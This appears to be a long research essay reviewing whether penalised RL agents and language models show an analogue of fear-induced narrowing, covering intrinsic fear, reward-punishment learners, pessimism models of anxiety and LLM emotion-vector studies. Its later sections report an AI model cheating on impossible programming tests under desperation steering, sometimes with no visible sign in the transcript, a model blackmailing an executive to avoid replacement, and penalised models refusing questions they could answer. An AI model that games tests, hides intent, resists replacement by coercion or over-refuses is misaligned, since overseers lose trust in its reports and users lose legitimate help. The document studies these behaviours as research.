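Mani's DQN agent carried early penalties over to safe cells. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite problem, in which a DQN agent forgets penalties it had learned correctly. A replay buffer usually holds only recent experience, so once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, uneventful episodes replace the old disasters in its buffer. The estimates for states near the disaster are then no longer corrected, and they drift as the network's shared weights change. Eventually the agent returns to the disaster and has to learn to avoid it again. A larger penalty does not help, because it disappears from the buffer with the rest. An agent that kept its estimates in a table would not have this problem, because the estimates would not share weights.

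Adventure Seeker is a small task designed to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right on each turn, with some random noise. The reward on each turn equals the position, so it is highest near the top, but a player that passes either end falls off and the episode ends. A simple policy of moving right below some threshold and left above it works well. A DQN agent quickly learned such a policy, but with further training it began to move right at every position, and fell.

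The proposed remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model, with its own memory. After each disaster, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers, learning to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Its output F for the next state then lowers the target that the agent learns from:

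target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the strength of the fear term, and the algorithm raises it gradually from zero. When a step ends in disaster, the target is r − λ. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the fear radius was 5. A step near the top gives a reward of almost 1, but if the fear model outputs 0.5 there, the fear term subtracts 20, about the reward for 20 steps at the top. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

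A fear model has to warn the agent early enough for it to recover. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some agents with a short fear radius kept failing because their fear models gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure. In the more successful runs, the model's output often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent that a state was becoming dangerous. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20. They also tried replaying disasters more often without a fear model, but this did no better than ordinary DQN.

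On three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a disaster, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary DQN agents. In Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the ordinary agents, and Lipton and colleagues suggest the agents with intrinsic fear may have been trading lives for points. The largest difference was in Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. The ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

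The Freeway result doesn't fit easily with the hypothesis that penalties narrow an agent's behaviour when it can avoid them without losing anything. A chicken that stays at the roadside should never be hit, so one might expect fear to keep it there. The researchers attribute the faster learning to the extra signal from the fear term, but they do not test why this signal led the chicken to cross the road.

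### When the fear term changes the best policy

Subtracting fear from the target changes the task, so the best policy may change too. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the best policy under fear earns at most λε less average reward per step than the original. If the original policy never enters the danger zone, the two earn the same average reward.

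If the best policy spends a tenth of its time in danger, the λ of 0.5 used for Atari gives a maximum loss of 0.05 per step. With the λ of 40 used for Adventure Seeker, the limit guarantees nothing once the best policy spends more than 2.5% of its time in danger, because the maximum loss then exceeds the largest possible reward. Fear is therefore most likely to make an agent overcautious in tasks where the best policy has to pass close to danger.

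The proof also assumes that the fear model outputs zero outside the danger zone. In practice, training on an equal mixture of dangerous and safe states exaggerates the risk. Suppose that 1% of the states an agent visits come shortly before a disaster, and that one state leads to disaster on 10% of visits. A well-trained fear model would output about 0.92 for that state instead of 0.1, because the mixture makes danger look 50 times more common than it is. A second theorem allows for classification errors and shows that the resulting loss shrinks as data accumulate, but it measures the errors against the labels and does not correct for this exaggeration.

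The danger buffer may add to the agent's caution because it keeps states from disasters early in training, when the agent had poor control. Some of those states may be safe now that it has learned better control. Mani's safety representations also predict how near a failure is, but they don't change the reward, so the agent can still decide that a risky state is worth entering.

Both designs make the agent cautious on purpose. The designer decides what counts as a disaster and, with intrinsic fear, how large the fear penalty should be. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this line of work and draws on the biology of fear, including how the frontal lobe inhibits it.

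### Separate learners for reward and punishment

An agent that keeps a single value estimate for each state cannot distinguish a state where nothing happens from one that gives +10 and −10 equally often, since both average zero. In 2017, Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour proposed an algorithm called MaxPain, which learns about rewards and punishments separately. The reward learner works like Q-learning and bases its predictions on the best next action. The punishment learner bases its predictions on the most painful next action, so it predicts the worst that could happen from each state. The agent weighs the two predictions when it chooses an action.

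The punishment learner predicts danger much further from its source than ordinary Q-learning does, because it doesn't account for the agent's option to step elsewhere. In Jueng's grid, with a pit penalty of 10 and γ = 0.95, it would predict a pain of 10 for the step into the pit and 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 8.57 at the start, four moves away. The prediction falls with each step away from the pits, so the agent has a direction to move in even before it has found any reward.

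*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) says the main advantage of MaxPain is that later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite what the agent has learned about punishment. It also describes a neural-network version for a wheeled robot in mazes, in which learning to avoid pain early on helped the robot reach goals later. But *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) reports that MaxPain did poorly at playing games. That comparison is not neutral, because the paper was promoting its own two-stream learner, which has adjustable weights meant to mimic mental disorders. Researchers are still developing successors to MaxPain, including a 2024 version that rewards policy entropy and *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

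In such designs, a fixed weight on punishment may be too high once the agent knows its surroundings. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* makes the weight depend on uncertainty. A separate fear learner triggers withdrawal, and its influence rises when recent outcomes have been surprising. As outcomes become predictable, the reward learner takes over again. The fear learner made exploration safer and slowed learning only a little, and experiments with people supported the idea that fear has more influence under uncertainty. If the fear learner's influence stays fixed, the model produces avoidance that resembles anxiety. The model assumes the fear response itself, but the response grows stronger or weaker through learning.

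### Plans that stop at a large loss

The withdrawal response in that model is Pavlovian, meaning that an expected good or bad event triggers it whether or not it helps. *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* found signs of such a response in people under threat of an electric shock, who were slower to act specifically when they had to act to avoid a punishment. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* fitted a learning model with a parameter for the tendency to hold back when punishment is likely. The parameter was higher in people with mood and anxiety disorders than in healthy volunteers, mainly because of a clear difference under threat. The difference was not statistically reliable in the safe condition.

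In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) looked for the same reflex in planning. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move gained or lost a fixed amount, and the volunteers had to plan two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group. The largest gain was always 140. The group with losses of 140 could always avoid them and still earn the maximum, but the other two groups often had to take a large loss to do so.

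In the model, planning is a search through possible sequences of moves. The search can stop at any point, and everything beyond that point counts as zero. It has one probability of stopping after a large loss and another for all other moves. If a person stops with probability s after a loss of 70 that leads to a gain of 140, the plan is worth −70 + (1 − s) × 140 to them. Its true value is 70, but its value to them is zero when s is one half and negative when s is higher.

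The fitted probability of stopping a search was higher after large losses in 40 of the 46 volunteers. Huys and colleagues consider this a reflex because the probability did not differ between the groups, even though stopping led to worse results in two of them. People could overcome it in short plans, accepting a loss of 70 to reach the gain behind it, but they often missed the same opportunity deeper in a long plan. When the model also included an attraction to boxes that had given good rewards before, it predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that searches every sequence to the end.

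The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this dislike of losses did not fully explain their choices, and the model still needed the extra stopping to fit them. A search that always stops at a loss of 100 misses a gain of 140 that follows it, so it values the sequence at −100. For dislike of losses alone to give that value, the loss would have to count as 240.

Volunteers with more depressive symptoms stopped more often after large losses, but all of them were healthy and their symptoms were mild. The theory behind the study links stopping to the brain chemical serotonin, and so predicts that people at risk of depression stop more often and that people in a depressive episode stop less often. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* compared depressed and healthy people but did not measure brain chemistry,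 so it could not test the link to serotonin directly.

This model describes narrowing more literally than the others in this section, because in it people consider fewer possibilities after a large loss. But the researchers built in the assumption that a loss can end the search and estimated the strength of this effect from people's choices, so the model does not explain why the effect occurs.

### Expecting to choose badly later

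Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, derive several features of anxiety from one mistaken belief. In ordinary Q-learning, a danger that the agent can avoid later does not matter now, because the update uses the highest estimate among the next actions. Zorowitz and colleagues replace that estimate with a mixture of the best and the worst:

w × (highest estimate) + (1 − w) × (lowest estimate)

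At w = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. At w = 0 the agent expects to choose the worst action at every later step. This expectation is false, because the agent still chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose a cell has two exits, one into a pit with a reward of −10 and one onto a route worth 5. If w is the weight on the better exit and 1 − w the weight on the worse one, the cell is worth 5 at w = 1, −2.5 at w = 0.5 and −10 at w = 0. Suppose the agent can also reach this cell from an earlier one, which has its own route worth 5. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the earlier cell is worth 5, about 1.3 and −9.5 in the three cases. When w is below 1, the pit lowers the value of earlier places where nothing bad happens, and the agent keeps further and further away. Zorowitz and colleagues point out the resemblance to anxiety disorders, in which people overestimate threats, come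 to fear more distant situations and avoid them persistently.

SARSA is cautious near the cliff in Sutton and Barto's grid for a similar reason, but its values accurately account for random moves that the agent actually makes. The pessimistic agent expects mistakes that it will not make. More experience does not correct this, because the error is in how the agent computes values, not in what it has observed.

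The model reproduces behaviour in a game where people earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Pessimistic agents cash out earlier, as anxious people do, because they expect to pump too many times if they continue. The model also predicts that anxiety should affect behaviour only when later choices affect the outcome. Results from a game with approaching predators support this. People with higher trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious) fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones, which attacked at once and so left no later choice to worry about.

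Pessimism can also explain why people avoid plans that begin with a large loss. An agent that expects to choose badly after the loss does not expect to win the money back. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest testing the two explanations by changing the gain that follows the loss. They say this should affect pessimistic agents but not people who stop thinking at the loss. This test may not separate the explanations, because people in the model of Huys and colleagues stop only some of the time, so a larger gain still makes the plan look better. Changing the worse of the options that follow the loss would separate them better. The table gives the value of a plan that loses 70 and then offers two options, with invented settings for each model.

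| Model | Options of +140 and −20 | Options of +200 and −20 | Options of +140 and −140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 70 | 130 | 70 |
| Stops after the loss with probability 0.6 | −14 | 10 | −14 |
| Pessimism, w = 0.5 | −10 | 20 | −70 |

Raising the gain from 140 to 200 makes the plan attractive in both models of caution. Making the worse option much worse affects only the pessimistic agent, because the other two consider only the best option.

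If the pessimistic agent learns its values step by step, low estimates spread across the whole grid until it expects no reward anywhere and stops acting. The researchers compare this to anxiety that turns into depression. When the pessimistic belief is corrected, these estimates do not rise immediately, because the agent has to relearn them all. This may be one reason why anxiety often returns after treatment.

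The model assumes pessimism and produces avoidance as a result. Zorowitz and colleagues chose values of w for their simulations and compared the general pattern with published findings, without estimating w for individual people. People usually prefer an option that leaves them a further choice, even if the choice brings no benefit. A new prediction of the model is that this preference should be weaker in anxious people, which the researchers left for later experiments to test.

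### Learned helplessness

Animals given inescapable shocks often fail to escape later shocks, even when they could. Zorowitz and colleagues credit Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan with an earlier, 2009 account of this learned helplessness, based on beliefs about how much control an agent's actions give it. Huys and Dayan's models cover a single choice and its outcome, whereas Zorowitz and colleagues study how such beliefs affect a sequence of choices.

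A simple example shows how a belief about control can produce inaction. Suppose an animal starts out thinking that every probability of escape, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After n failed attempts, it estimates its chance of escape as 1/(n + 2). If escaping a shock has a reward of 10 and the effort of each attempt has a reward of −1, the first attempt has an expected net reward of 4. After nine failures, the estimated chance of escape is 1/11, so another attempt has an expected net reward of about −0.09 and the animal stops trying.

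Stopping is reasonable if escape is impossible. It becomes a mistake when the animal is moved to a box it could escape from and applies its old estimate there. The hot-stove effect then keeps the wrong estimate in place. The resulting inaction depends on the assumption that the animal treats the new box like the old one, since an animal that started afresh in each box would try again.

### Worry as planning for the worst

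Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan model risk aversion with CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), they fitted α, which sets the degree of caution, to people's choices in a task with two successive decisions, and found that many participants were highly risk-averse. A planner of this type would accept the first plan in the table above, which loses 70 and then gains 140, because its outcomes are certain.

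A planner facing a sequence of choices can fix its CVaR risk level at the start and apply it to the whole sequence, or apply the same level again at every step. These two versions can lead to very different behaviour. At α = 0.1, the first planner accepts 100 tries of the earlier gamble that pays +1 or −5, because bad luck averages out over the sequence. The second treats every try as a loss of 5, so it values the sequence at −500.

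Gagne and Dayan (2022), in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, extend the idea to worry. An agent can improve its value estimates between actions by replaying remembered or imagined events, and an efficient agent replays those that would most improve its later choices. Mahajan and Seymour describe the model as doing this with CVaR as the objective. For an agent that cares only about the worst outcomes, the useful events to replay are mostly disasters, so its planning resembles worry and rumination. This focus on disasters follows from the model's assumption that the agent is averse to risk.

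Replaying bad options can also help an agent that has no special aversion to risk. In *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022) began with the finding that people who did well at a planning task tended to replay actions they had found to be poor. They show that this is the right strategy for an agent that forgets, because it has to keep reminding itself what to avoid. A DQN agent on the hill in Adventure Seeker also needs such reminders, although replaying disasters more often did not help it.

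Behaviour alone may not reveal whether an animal is averse to risk or expects danger. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* fitted a model of this kind to mice exploring an unfamiliar object. The data did not show whether mice that made shorter, more cautious visits had a lower α or a more pessimistic initial belief about the danger.

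### Waiting for the danger to pass

Anxious animals and people often hesitate before approaching a reward when there is a threat nearby, even if hesitation seems to gain them nothing. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, argues that hesitation can minimise losses if threats and rewards tend to occur together. For example, a predator is more likely to be near the food its prey is looking for, and may move on if the prey waits.

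Suppose that when food appears, an animal has a 30% risk of meeting a predator, and that this risk halves every second. The animal loses 10 points if it is attacked and 0.5 points for each second it waits. The best delay is about 2 seconds, or about 3 seconds if an attack loses it 20 points. If the risk stays at 30% however long the animal waits, it should not wait at all. A delay that grows with the size and probability of the threat is therefore evidence that its purpose is to reduce harm.

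In Bach's computer game, players collected tokens near a sleeping predator and lost them all if it woke. They hesitated longer when they had more to lose, and more anxious players slowed down more. *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, a review of computational work on anxious personality, interprets this as a sign that anxious people start with different expectations of threat. The pessimism model of Zorowitz and colleagues can also reproduce the slowing, but only with the added assumption that people act more slowly when an action is less attractive, whereas in Bach's account the delay itself is useful.

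A follow-up study, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, found that people hesitate less when hesitation makes an attack more likely, so at least part of the response depends on its consequences. By contrast, in the planning task of Huys and colleagues, people who came to a large loss stopped thinking ahead just as often when stopping cost them money. In a separate part of the follow-up without any threat, people also behaved as if they believed that predators and rewards went together, but this does not prove that the belief caused their hesitation.

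## Do punished agents show an analogue of fear-induced narrowing?

Fear narrows attention toward the threat, speeds up decisions about it, biases memory toward emotional material and pushes people to avoid or flee, according to Goldenberg and Gross (2026) in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* These changes last longer than a reflex and fade once the situation is over.

An agent that penalties have made cautious may look frightened even though its caution has different causes from fear. To count as a functional analogue, its caution must have the same causes and effects as fear-induced narrowing. The table lists six features of this narrowing, with a verdict on each for agents that learned from penalties.

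| Feature | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer actions considered | partly met | Agents visit fewer places, but they still evaluate every action |
| Information avoided | partly met | Agents avoid penalised actions that would have taught them something, which can be the best policy |
| Threat generalised too widely | met | Low estimates spread from dangerous cells to safe ones, and from hard questions to easy ones |
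| Avoidance that outlasts the danger | partly met | It follows from the learning rules, but unpunished habits also persist |
| Worse performance on complex or changed tasks | partly met on complex tasks, untested on changed ones | Results on complex tasks conflict, and matched comparisons after a change are scarce |
| A temporary state that a threat switches on | not met | The penalty changes the network's weights and is absent when the trained agent acts |

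Comparing punished agents with unpunished ones also matters, because unpunished agents can behave the same way. In MysteryPath, a tiny reward for re-entering familiar cells reduced success almost as much as the penalty for falling did.

### Fewer actions, less information

A DQN agent computes a value for every available action each time it moves, and a PPO policy gives every action a probability, so neither can overlook an action as a frightened person might overlook an exit. A penalty makes the agent choose an action less often, but the agent still evaluates it. Only an agent that searches through possible sequences of moves could consider fewer of them. People do this in the planning model of Huys and colleagues, but the researchers built the narrowing into the model.

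Agents visit fewer places after penalties, but their behaviour in those places is not always rigid. MysteryPath agents kept choosing quite randomly among safe moves, whereas the DQN agent on the island shuttled between two or three cells. The way each algorithm chooses moves may explain part of the difference, because the same low estimates can produce either repetitive or aimless behaviour. For example, penalties might leave an agent with estimates of −2.38, −2.39, −2.40 and −2.40 for its four moves. A DQN agent that always takes the highest estimate would make the first move every time, while an agent that chose each move with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate would pick each of the four between 24.8% and 25.3% of the time.

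Penalised agents also miss information. An agent that stays on the known part of a path never learns where the rest goes. *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, an essay that proposes a change to how agents train, describes a similar problem in Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube. Its designers varied the simulated physics between episodes, so the hand had to work out the conditions at the start of each one. It might have learned a lot from a few seconds of stretching and shaking. But the essay argues that the hand could never learn to do this, because dropping the cube brought a penalty and ended the episode.

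Avoiding information in this way can be the best policy. Suppose shaking the hand adds 3 points on average to the rest of the episode but has a 10% chance of dropping the cube. If a drop loses 20 points, shaking is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point and the agent should do it, but if a drop loses 50 points, shaking is worth 3 − 5 = −2 points and the agent should not.

The essay proposes setting all rewards to zero for a short period at the start of each episode. The agent would still have a reason to explore, because what it learned would raise its later rewards. The essay's author knew of no one who had tried this. Dropping the cube during this period would still reduce later rewards, because the hand could no longer turn it. To prevent this in a simulator, the designers would have to reset the episode when the period ends.

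People sometimes avoid information even when it is free, and the same behaviour in a penalised agent would be better evidence of something like fear. To test for it, researchers could offer the agent an informative action that carries no risk and see whether it declines. The test would need an unpunished control, because an agent can neglect easily available information without having been punished for seeking it. In MemoryS13, where the agent must look for an object near the start, three of the networks that Malegaonkar and colleagues trained did no better than guessing even without a penalty. With the E3B exploration bonus, their success rose by 0.42 to 0.48, and every run reached at least 0.68. The networks could evidently do the task, so without the bonus they had probably not learned to look.

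### Fear that spreads and lasts

The clearest parallel with fear is that caution spreads to safe situations. The DQN agent of Mani and colleagues gave low estimates to safe cells as well as risky ones, and the language models of Che and colleagues almost stopped answering easy questions because of losses on hard ones. Zorowitz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in anxiety disorders.

A network whose estimates share weights spreads rewards as well as penalties, so an early success could make nearby cells look better than they are. But an agent that overrates a cell goes there and corrects its estimate, whereas the hot-stove effect preserves estimates that are too low. This gives reason to expect lasting overgeneralisation from penalties in particular. Not every penalised agent overgeneralises, though. Value estimates in MysteryPath were accurate, and an agent that kept its estimates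 in a table would hardly spread them at all.

The hot-stove effect also predicts that avoidance will outlast the danger. Suppose an agent has learned that a door leads to a loss of 10 and that its usual route is worth 4. The danger then disappears, and the door leads to a reward of 5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the agent has to go through the door eight times before its estimate rises from −10 to above 4. If it has four actions and chooses at random 10% of the time, it picks the door in 2.5% of its decisions there, so eight trips take about 320 decisions on average. If it chooses at random 1% of the time, they take about 3,200.

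An agent that had never been through the door would also be slow to start using it. If its estimate for the door started at 0, it would need five visits, or about 200 decisions at the higher rate of exploration. In this example, most of the delay comes from having a tolerable alternative, and the earlier punishment makes the delay 60% longer than it would otherwise be. An experiment that only removed a hazard and timed the agent's return would overestimate the effect of punishment.

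The delay becomes permanent if the designers stop training, because an agent with fixed weights can't revise its estimates. It will keep avoiding a hazard that no longer exists, unless it has learned to recognise that the hazard is gone. It will also keep walking to where a goal used to be, so its persistent avoidance isn't evidence of anything specific to fear.

Agents can also stop avoiding disasters too soon, as Lipton and colleagues' DQN agents did when they forgot what they had learned to avoid.

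### Does punishment make agents less flexible?

Psychologists care about fear-induced narrowing partly because it may harm work that requires flexibility. To test for a similar effect in artificial agents, researchers would need to train matched agents on the same task, one with rewards and one with penalties, and then change the task or remove the hazard. Such experiments seem to be scarce.

It is hard to compare punished and rewarded agents fairly. In a task of fixed length, researchers could turn penalties into rewards by adding a constant to the reward at every step, without changing the best policy. Any difference between the two agents would then come from how they learned, such as what they tried early on. If an agent can end its episodes early, the constant can also change the best policy, so the two agents are no longer learning the same task.

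The nearest evidence comes from three experiments that researchers designed for other purposes, and none of it shows that punishment leaves lasting damage.

- MysteryPath tests flexibility in a limited sense, because the path changes every episode and the agent must discover it again. The penalty stopped every network from doing so, but with an exploration bonus the two best networks did about as well under the penalty as without it.
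- On the AIME problems, which are much harder than the other tests, the model that Zhu and colleagues trained only on its wrong answers solved more in 256 attempts than the one trained only on its correct answers. The difference is only three problems out of 30, but it runs against the idea that punishment makes a model less flexible.
- The predictor of danger that Mani and colleagues transferred between tasks gave a new agent a head start, so experience of failure can help on a changed task if the agent stores it as information about where the danger lies.

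These experiments don't settle the question, because the training and test episodes in MysteryPath follow the same rules, and the mathematics problems vary in difficulty but not in kind. An agent trained under heavy penalties might still struggle if the rules changed, for example if stepping on lava became the only way to reach the goal.

### Training signal and present state

A penalty and a fright differ mainly in when they take effect. A fright immediately but temporarily changes how an animal thinks. A penalty produces an error that the algorithm uses to adjust the network's weights during training. After training, the agent usually receives no reward, and by then its caution near water is a fixed response to what it observes, just like its movement toward the goal.

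We could detect a temporary state by giving an agent the same observation after different histories and comparing its behaviour. A deer that has just escaped a wolf will probably behave differently in a familiar clearing from one that has been grazing quietly. The DQN agent on the island sees only the current image of the grid and carries nothing over from earlier steps, so unless it explores at random, it makes the same move whether or not it has just come close to the water.

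Agents with memory could have a state resembling fear. In MysteryPath, an agent that falls can store which cell was unsafe and avoid it for the rest of the episode. The effect of the fall would resemble fear only if it also made the agent more cautious everywhere for a while, including in cells it had already crossed safely.

Even algorithms named after fear may lack a state of this kind. In Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method, the fear model changes the agent's learning target but plays no part in choosing actions after training. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* comes closer, with a fear response that grows stronger after surprising recent outcomes, but the researchers designed it themselves.

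### Anxious prompts

Language models might be a better place to look for a temporary state like fear. A user's message affects a model's replies for the rest of the conversation without changing its weights, so a frightening message resembles a fright more closely than a training penalty does.

The earliest results point away from narrowing, which would have meant less exploration. In the first version of *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), GPT-3.5 was given anxiety-inducing prompts and then a bandit task, which requires repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs. After these prompts, the model explored more, made less use of what it had learned, and performed worse.

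A later version of the study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023), covered twelve models. It kept the first version's test of social bias but left out the bandit task. The researchers gave the models a psychiatric questionnaire on anxiety and continued with the six whose answers were consistent. All six scored as more anxious after an anxiety-inducing text than after a neutral one.

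The effect on bias is harder to interpret. The test asks, for example, whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without giving evidence about either. Anxious and neutral texts both made models more likely to pick a person than no text did, by about the same amount, so much of the effect may have come from adding any text before the question. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were followed by slightly more biased answers, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its original level. This suggests that the rise in reported anxiety persists within a conversation, but it does not show whether a model considers fewer options.

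Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, measured narrowing more directly with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 per card and gain money overall. Before the game, the researchers asked each model to imagine a scene that would evoke an emotion, without naming the emotion. They tested four models with three agent designs and ran each combination 18 times.

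The induced emotions had no significant effect on long-run results. The researchers then examined anger, which their method evoked most reliably. In one combination, a Qwen2.5-7B agent that received a list of past results settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when anger was induced, while GPT-oss-20b with the same design settled later. The Qwen result is unlikely to be chance, since its p-value of 0.0003 would remain significant after a correction for twelve combinations. But it shows narrowing in one model under anger, and settling earlier did not reliably lead to worse choices.

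Anger is also a poor substitute for fear. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares language models' choices with human ones, using as its standard the finding that anger makes people perceive less risk and take more risks, while fear does the opposite.

### Emotion representations

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result, called an emotion vector, can be used to measure how strongly the model is representing that emotion at any point in a text. Adding the vector to the network's activity, which is called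 steering, strengthens the representation.

A threat activates these vectors. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and the rest of the message stayed the same, the "terrified" vector became more active, most clearly just before the model's reply.

Steering also changes behaviour, but not in the way we would expect from narrowing. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when steered away from desperation and in about 70% when steered strongly toward it. Steering toward calm reduced cheating. When steered toward desperation, the model used tactics it would usually have rejected, so it was not limiting itself to fewer options.

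Nervousness had an effect closer to ordinary caution. In another test, an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Steering an early version of the model away from nervousness made blackmail more likely, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. This suggests that a representation of nervousness can hold back risky behaviour, but the experiment did not measure whether nervousness made the model consider fewer actions or attend to fewer cues.

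Sofroniew and colleagues found that these representations mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, with no clear evidence of a lasting emotional state in the assistant. An early threat could still influence later replies without such a state, because the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. The researchers therefore doubt that persistence is the right test for this type of network.

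*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar emotion vectors in two small open models. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and their positions on that scale correlated with human ratings at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. So the representations are probably not peculiar to Anthropic's training.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of steering on problem solving in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They steered Qwen3-8B along scales of emotional pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, each running from −10 to 10. An agent built on the model succeeded most often in a mildly unpleasant state (−3), with a success rate 16% higher than in the neutral state. It also produced more workable plans there and was more willing to discard a plan and start again, which is the opposite of rigid thinking.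 Stronger unpleasantness reduced success.

A low sense of control did more harm. Steering toward a greater sense of control produced 80% more workable plans on average than steering toward less. Fear is usually unpleasant, intense and low in control, so it combines a state that helped when mild with one that hurt. The researchers reported the effects of each scale separately, so their results don't show the effect of combining them.

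*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering the emotions of a model that handles both images and text shifts its decision criterion for assessing hazards, which is how much evidence it needs before it calls something dangerous. Suppose a model flags 70% of real hazards and 10% of harmless scenes. With a lower criterion, it might flag 85% of the hazards and 22% of the harmless scenes. It would then be more cautious, but no better or worse at telling the two apart. Narrowed attention would probably make it worse at telling them apart, at least when it has to notice several cues.

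Goldenberg and Gross argue that none of this amounts to functional emotion, because emotion in people reorganises thinking as a whole. They say a language model's computation has the same structure whatever the text, so its emotion representations neither narrow attention nor speed up decisions. That doesn't follow, because a model with a fixed structure can still vary how much attention it gives each part of a text, and a model that reasons before answering can reason for a longer or shorter time. Fear could change both, and researchers could measure the changes. Some results do suggest faster decisions. The angry Qwen agent settled early, and Sun, Li and colleagues found that strong steering on intensity or control tended to make the model end its reasoning early. But the evidence doesn't yet show the broad, sustained change that Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

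There is also little evidence that punishment produces these states. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model acquired its emotion representations mainly by learning to predict human writing. Its later training as an assistant made the gloomy and brooding vectors more active and the playful and enthusiastic ones less active. That training can include penalties, but the study did not separate their effects from those of rewards or of imitating examples.

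### Would punishment be a poor motivator?

If punishment narrows what a learner tries, and this makes it worse at complex work, then anyone who wants capable AI has a practical reason to avoid punishment. This would reassure people who worry that future AI systems might suffer, because developers would avoid punishment even if they did not care about the systems' welfare.

Some evidence suggests that punished agents do show an analogue of fear-induced narrowing. Penalties stopped every network in MysteryPath from learning, left a simulated hand motionless and taught language models to refuse questions they could answer. The problem is worst for hard tasks, because a learner that rarely succeeds collects many penalties before its first reward. These are also the tasks where we would most want advanced systems to be flexible.

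But punishment does not always narrow behaviour. Language models that Zhu and colleagues trained only on their mistakes kept more variety in their answers than models trained only on their successes. When penalties do narrow behaviour, designers can often correct this by adding an exploration bonus, as in MysteryPath, or by starting with weak penalties and strengthening them as the agent improves. If the penalised agent then performs as well as an unpenalised one, the developer no longer has a practical reason to avoid the penalty.

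The argument also applies only to work that needs flexibility. A system that monitors a valve or checks identical forms may lose nothing from narrow behaviour, and a developer might welcome its caution. If the results on Qwen3-8B apply more widely, mildly unpleasant states could improve planning. The argument would then count against severe punishment but not mild punishment.

None of the evidence shows that any artificial agent feels fear. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience, and an agent on a grid has far less in common with a frightened animal than a language model does. If some future system could suffer, avoiding punishment might not prevent it. The sign of the system's rewards would be a poor guide to whether it suffered, because a designer can often make every reward positive without changing the best policy.

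The best practical case against punishment may be its side effects. In one study, steering Claude toward desperation made it cheat on programming tasks, which gives developers a reason to keep a model calm that is unrelated to exploration. But the study also warns against simply penalising a model for expressing negative emotions, because the model might learn to hide them. In one of the tasks, the steered model cheated in every attempt, and the example transcript contained no visible sign of desperation.
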